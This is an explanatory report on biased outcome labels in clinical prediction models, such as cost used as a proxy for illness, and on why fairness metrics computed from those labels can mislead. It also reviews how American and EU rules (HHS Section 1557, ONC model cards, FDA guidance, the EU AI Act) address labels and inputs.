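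Replacing the label is usually the easiest remedy if the records already contain one that seems better, but the team still has to check that it is.

Combining labels works best when some overstate a group's need and others understate it. Suppose that for equally sick patients, counting diagnoses understates group B's need by 10%, while counting emergency visits overstates it by 30%. Giving diagnoses three-quarters of the weight would cancel the errors, since 0.75 × (−10%) + 0.25 × 30% = 0. But calculating that weight requires already knowing the true need. If both labels understated B's need, no weighted average of them could remove the error.

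The manufacturer of the care management algorithm tested a combined label, which removed most of the excess illness. Obermeyer said in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* that his team had found similar results in many other settings.

The most direct way to find cases missing from the records is to collect more accurate outcome data for a random sample of patients. In the earlier example, doctors diagnosed a disease in 9% of group A and 6% of group B, although 10% of each group had it. A large health system could test 500 randomly chosen undiagnosed people from each group. It would expect to find about 5 cases in A and 21 in B. It would then estimate that about 10% of group B has the disease (6% + 94% × 21/500), with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points.

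With 1,000 tests, the system would find fewer than 30 cases, which is enough to correct each group's average but too few to train a new model. The team could multiply the predictions for B by 10/6, but this would be right only if doctors missed the same share of cases among every kind of patient in B. The estimate would also be wrong if the people who refused the test were sicker or healthier than those who accepted.

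Modelling the errors avoids new tests but needs more detailed records. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues say that unequal underdiagnosis can't be solved with only the usual inputs and outcomes, so they added negative tests and the stage of disease at diagnosis. In a simulation where the test missed some cases, their method's predictions were better calibrated than an ordinary model's, but it estimated a 65% chance that early disease would progress in each period, when the true figure was 10%. A hospital should therefore be wary of using the fitted model to explain why a group has worse health, even if its predictions improve.

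Changing the inputs can limit the damage from a bad label. For example, dropping an input helps if it is related in opposite directions to the label and the true outcome. Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels caused the most unfairness in datasets whose inputs gave strong clues to group membership. But removing those clues does not provide the missing information about who is actually ill. Neither does changing the type of model, although it can reduce errors that remain after the label has been improved.

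### Why equal error rates can mislead

Developers often try to correct a model by making its error rates equal across groups. Fairlearn's guide to fairness software, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, defines a standard called equalised odds, which requires a model to identify the same share of positive cases in each group and wrongly flag the same share of negative cases. A looser standard, equal opportunity, requires only that the model identify the same share of positive cases. Both standards count errors by comparing the model's predictions with the labels, which are assumed to be correct.

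In another invented example, groups A and B again have 100 ill patients each. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of them in A and 60 in B. A model flags 70 ill patients in each group, so it finds disease equally well in both. In A, doctors miss only unusual cases, which the model tends to miss too. In B, they also miss many ordinary cases, which the model is more likely to find.

| Ill patients flagged | Group A | Group B before the correction | Group B after the correction |
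|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 66 of 90 (73%) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |
| Undiagnosed | 4 of 10 (40%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

An auditor who has only the recorded diagnoses sees that the model detects 80% of diagnosed cases in group B and 73% in group A, and concludes that it works better for B. Raising the threshold for B makes these recorded rates equal, but the model then detects a smaller share of the patients who are actually ill in B than in A.

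False alarm rates mislead the auditor in the same way. Suppose the original model also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients in each group, an actual false alarm rate of 10%. The auditor also counts as false alarms the undiagnosed patients whom the model correctly flagged, so the measured rate is 10.3% in A (94 of 910) and 11.9% in B (112 of 940). Equalising these rates would again mean flagging fewer people in B.

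Equal opportunity can work with an incomplete label if doctors miss cases at random within each group. The diagnosed patients are then a fair sample of all the ill patients, so:

P(flagged | diagnosed, g) = P(flagged | ill, g)

Making the left-hand side equal across groups also makes the right-hand side equal. Mhasawade and colleagues cite researchers who have used fairness constraints to recover from biased data. But doctors rarely miss cases at random, because symptoms, other illnesses and access to care affect who gets tested. Even if doctors did miss cases at random, equalising false alarms across groups would still be wrong.

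Mhasawade and colleagues also tested a related correction on the synthetic care management data. They trained a model to predict cost without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, where the real programme began asking doctors to consider patients, White patients had higher costs but fewer chronic conditions than Black patients. A developer who trusted the cost label might try to correct the cost difference by adding race as an input.

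When the researchers did this, costs at that score became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. The model had learned that Black patients cost less than White patients with otherwise similar records, so it gave Black patients lower scores. The experiment compared average outcomes at equal scores rather than error rates, but the cause is the same. The correction made the model follow the biased label more closely. The result also depends on chronic conditions being an unbiased measure, which they may not be.

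*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports guidance against using such rates to look for bias, because they can also differ when a disease is more common in one group.

### When the audit measure is also biased

An audit can give the wrong result if the outcome it uses is flawed. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, measured how large this distortion can be. They used breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients. Each scan had two outlines of the tumour, one drawn by software and one by experts, with 16 radiologists sharing the work.

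The researchers trained models to outline tumours and scored them by how much their outlines overlapped with the benchmark, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The software's own outlines were less accurate for younger patients.

| Outlines used in training | Outlines used in testing | Score, aged 40 or under | Score, aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Experts' | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
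| Experts' | Software's | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Software's | Experts' | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

The first model's age gap looked 40% larger when the researchers tested the model against the software's outlines. Training on those outlines made the real gap 66% larger. The flawed benchmark exaggerated the disparity in this experiment, but the researchers warn that such a benchmark could also hide one. This is more likely when the model has learned the benchmark's mistakes, as it might if developers both trained and tested it on the software's outlines.

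Better outlines did not remove the whole gap. Younger patients' tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size. Giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard scans in training still left a gap of 0.036. The expert outlines may also be imperfect, because dense breast tissue, which is more common in younger women, can hide a tumour's edges from radiologists as well as software.

Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to identify a biased label when no unbiased outcome is available. One option is to compare several outcomes that have different weaknesses. If Black patients have more diagnoses, worse blood pressure and worse self-rated health than White patients with the same score, the gap is harder to attribute to a flaw in any one measure. If the measures give different results, the hospital may need to test a random sample of patients before it changes anything.

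### Have corrections changed patients' care?

There is little evidence from deployed systems on how to correct these biases. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that tried to reduce bias in clinical algorithms. All 35 used past data, and none tested a remedy in clinical use. Only three, including the care management and knee pain studies, changed the outcome that the model predicted.

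Most of the studies reported that their remedies reduced bias, as measured by fairness metrics. But a metric calculated from a biased label can improve while ill patients end up worse off, as in the invented example. The review covered research only up to November 2022, so it would have missed any later trials.

On the American kidney transplant list, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose after programmes corrected these candidates' waiting times. This is the clearest sign of a change in care. The correction undid the effect of a race multiplier and did not involve a new label. Maryland's primary care programme uses a label other than cost, but checking its model for bias cannot show how patients would have fared under a cost label.

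Duke Health, an American health system, evaluates models in stages that could produce better evidence. Developers first test a model on past data, then run it on current patients without showing staff the results. Next, they try it with a small group of users and compare it with existing practice before releasing it widely. All 35 studies in the review belong to the first stage. A health system that wanted to replace a cost score could randomly assign some clinics to keep it and others to use a health score, then compare how many patients in each group enrolled and how many later needed emergency care.

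## What do regulators require of developers and hospitals?

Most rules on clinical prediction models deal more directly with a model's inputs than with its label. The main American civil rights rule governs how hospitals and insurers use the models, while the European Union's AI Act mostly governs how developers build them.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Label | Inputs | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
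| US ban on discrimination through decision tools | Hospitals, doctors and insurers with federal funding | Only if using the tool discriminates | Only if using the tool discriminates | Only if using the tool discriminates |
| US duty to identify and reduce risks | Hospitals, doctors and insurers with federal funding | Not directly | Yes, if they measure race, sex, age or another listed characteristic | No |
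| US transparency rule for health record software | Software developers | Partly, through disclosure | Yes, through disclosure | No |
| US draft guidance on AI devices | Device makers, but not binding | Yes, as the "reference standard" | Yes, as part of the model's description | Yes, as part of the model's description |
| EU AI Act | Mainly developers of high-risk systems | Yes, through assumptions about what the data measure | Yes | Partly, through documentation |

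### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from paper flowcharts and kidney-function equations to AI, including software that insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary.

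Scheduling, billing and staffing software is exempt when it is unrelated to clinical decisions. A model that predicts missed appointments so that a clinic can double-book those slots would probably be exempt, even if it makes some groups wait longer. Care management software is probably covered, because a place in the programme affects the care a patient gets. HHS also cited the 2019 study of the care management algorithm when explaining which tools it had in mind.

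The part of the rule on these tools, 45 CFR 92.210, has three paragraphs:

- Paragraph (a) bans discrimination through the use of any such tool. It took effect in July 2024.
- Paragraph (b) requires reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" any of the six characteristics. It has applied since May 2025.
- Paragraph (c) requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool that paragraph (b) covers. It has also applied since May 2025.

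In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) lists those parts. Section 92.210 is not among them and remains in force.

### Would a cost label escape the duty to identify risks?

Paragraph (b) would not cover a cost model if none of its inputs measured a listed characteristic. The model in the invented care programme used only last year's bill, so a hospital would not have to identify it. Paragraph (c) would not apply either, because it covers only tools that fall under paragraph (b).

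The real care management algorithm excluded race but used age and sex, so a hospital would still have to identify it and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it. Paragraph (c) does not limit this to discrimination by age or sex, so the hospital should arguably check for racial bias too.

In *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health organisations, HHS wrote that efforts to reduce risk may vary with the input. It expected race to get more scrutiny than age, because age is more likely to have a sound clinical purpose. A hospital could therefore argue that it had done enough by checking that the model used age sensibly.

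The letter suggests that hospitals ask vendors about input variables, read published research and consult registries of AI tools. It also suggests testing whether a tool's output changes with the recorded race, sex or other listed characteristic. The cost algorithm would pass that test for race. The letter does not suggest asking what the developers trained a tool to predict. A hospital that read the research would probably find the 2019 study, but could easily miss the same fault in a less famous model.

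HHS sometimes reads the duty more broadly. The letter gives pulse oximeters as an example of a tool whose risks a hospital may have to reduce, for instance by training staff to consider other signs of breathing trouble. An oximeter has no input for race. If the duty covers oximeters because their errors differ by skin colour, it could also cover a cost model whose errors differ by race. But this example comes from a letter, and a court might give more weight to the rule's wording.

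The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the rule did not directly address implicit bias, which it considers responsible for much of the bias in health care AI. The rule's focus on inputs could also encourage hospitals to remove race from a model without checking the effect. That would be a mistake for a model like the colorectal cancer model, where including race improved predictions for Black patients.

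### Does unequal treatment count if nobody intended it?

Paragraph (a) covers every decision tool, whatever its inputs, so it could apply to a cost label that paragraph (b) does not cover. Showing that using the label amounts to discrimination is difficult, because the developers left race out on purpose and a hospital could say it bought the software to control spending.

American civil rights law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice has unequal effects. Training an algorithm to predict cost most naturally falls under disparate impact. In July 2026, HHS removed liability for disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers race in federally funded programmes. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

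It is unsettled whether this change affects Section 1557. In *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, describes the change as limited to Title VI. In *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, the health law scholar Rosenbaum (2026) calls disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557. But Section 1557's ban on racial discrimination comes from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that the change applies to Section 1557 too.

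The July change could also affect how hospitals correct a biased model. HHS deleted a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital might now face a complaint if it added points to Black patients' cost scores. Training the model to predict illness instead of spending would be easier to defend, because patients with identical records would still get identical scores.

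### Has anyone enforced the rule?

HHS does not appear to have announced any penalty or settlement under 45 CFR 92.210, but its civil rights office has acted on decision tools before. During the covid-19 pandemic, it examined state plans for rationing hospital care, some of which risked ranking disabled people lower without assessing them individually. Six states revised their plans.

The office still enforces Section 1557 in other areas. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that Duke University's medical school had violated Section 1557 and Title VI. The case concerned student admissions, not a clinical tool. That June, HHS had said it would continue to enforce the 2024 rule's protections against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

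### What software developers must disclose

Another American rule applies to companies that make electronic health record software. ASTP, the federal health technology office also known as ONC, runs a certification programme for this software. According to Healthcare Dive, certified software can qualify for incentives in federal programmes.

Since the start of 2025, developers have had to give users detailed information about any predictive tool they supply as part of certified software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 required items, including the make-up of the training data, fairness tests and a maintenance schedule. The list also includes the tool's intended use and patients and its known risks, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Officials often call this information a "model card".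 Developers must also manage the tool's risks and publish a summary of how they do so.

A model card could reveal a poor label, because the regulation requires developers to describe both the value a tool produces and its intended use. If a vendor wrote that its tool predicted next year's spending and was meant to find patients with complex health needs, a careful buyer would notice the mismatch. But the vendor could instead call the output a "health risk score", as Obermeyer said many did, and report fairness tests that used only spending as the outcome.

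A proposed rule, HTI-5, would remove the model card requirements completely, according to ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. This is one of the rule's revisions to the programme's 60 certification criteria, of which it would remove 34 and revise seven. The rule was issued around the start of 2026 and was still a proposal in August 2026. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advised developers not to remove anything yet.

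### Guidance for medical devices

The FDA reviews some clinical models as medical devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what makers should submit before selling a device that uses AI. One item, the reference standard, bears on the choice of label. It is the result that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. For a model that detects tumours, this could be a biopsy or the opinion of several radiologists.

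Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* says the draft guidance attributes bias to "erroneous assumptions in the machine learning process" as well as to limited training data. Those assumptions could include a badly chosen label. However, a device maker could fully describe its reference standard and still have chosen a poor one. For example, a device that graded knee X-rays as radiologists do could meet a well-documented standard and still miss damage that causes pain.

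The FDA's guidance will not be binding even when it is final. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May 2026. It would probably not apply to care management software, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software from the definition of a device, including software that analyses past insurance claims to predict future use of care.

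### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, deals with labels more directly than any of the American rules. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Developers must have suitable practices for managing these data, which cover, among other things:

- the relevant design choices;
- the preparation of the data, including labelling;
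- assumptions, especially about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent";
- whether the available data are suitable;
- possible biases that could harm people's health or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and ways to prevent or reduce them.

Under the item on assumptions, a developer who used spending as a proxy for illness would have to state that assumption and examine whether it could cause bias. Article 10 separately requires the data to be sufficiently representative, so a developer could not meet the whole article just by including enough patients from each group. Developers must also pay special attention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when low risk scores lead doctors to order fewer tests.

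Article 10 barely covers the choice between a regression and a neural network, but Annex IV of the Act requires developers to document their main design choices, the general logic of their algorithms and "what the system is designed to optimise for". Regulators can ask for these documents, but hospitals have no general right to see them. Hospitals' duties under Article 26 include making sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

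The EU AI Act does not ban particular labels. A developer could record a weak argument for using a proxy as the label, test the model against the same proxy and claim to have examined it for bias. The effect of Article 10 will depend on whether inspectors expect developers to test the model against a second outcome as well.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, including medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale.

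The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act. These include systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. A public care programme could therefore have to comply earlier than a device maker. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, so the duties may not apply to an older model unless its developer changes the design significantly.

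### Are stronger duties worth the cost?

When HHS consulted on its decision tools rule, some health organisations objected that they had not designed most of the tools they used and often did not know how the tools worked. They said that auditing every tool was unrealistic and warned that the extra work would add to staff burnout. Some thought a doctor should be liable only if a reasonable doctor would have known the tool was likely to discriminate.

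HHS required only "reasonable efforts" and said it would expect more of a large hospital than of a small practice. It refused to automatically protect organisations that used a tool as its developer intended. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* supports that refusal, arguing that such protection would let developers and hospitals blame each other when a tool caused harm.

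Other commenters wanted hospitals to tell patients which tools they used, because patients could not otherwise know that someone had broken the rule. HHS declined, citing the cost and how often hospitals change their tools. As a result, few patients will be able to complain about a biased label. For example, a patient may be denied a nurse's visits because a model that predicts costs ranked them too low, and never learn that the score exists.

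Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the government wants to drop the model card requirement partly because nobody has shown that the cards are clinically useful. Officials also say that some certification requirements burden software companies too heavily. But the model card rule had been in effect for only about a year when they proposed withdrawing it, which left little time to collect evidence. The Regulatory Review argues that the proposal weakens oversight when oversight should be getting stronger.

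In Europe, the dispute has been over whether AI medical devices should face two sets of rules. Medical devices already need approval under their own EU regulations, and industry associations wanted the AI requirements to apply only through those. The European Parliament proposed a change along these lines, but the final amendment left it out, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Device makers will therefore have to meet both sets of rules, which will cost them more, and small companies may delay useful products or not sell them in Europe.

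A stronger duty could require developers to name the label in plain words, which would take very little work because they already know what it is. Checking the label against another measure of illness in each group would take more work, and a small hospital may have too few patients to do it. A developer could run the check once for all its customers, but the result might not hold at every hospital, because barriers to care differ from place to place.
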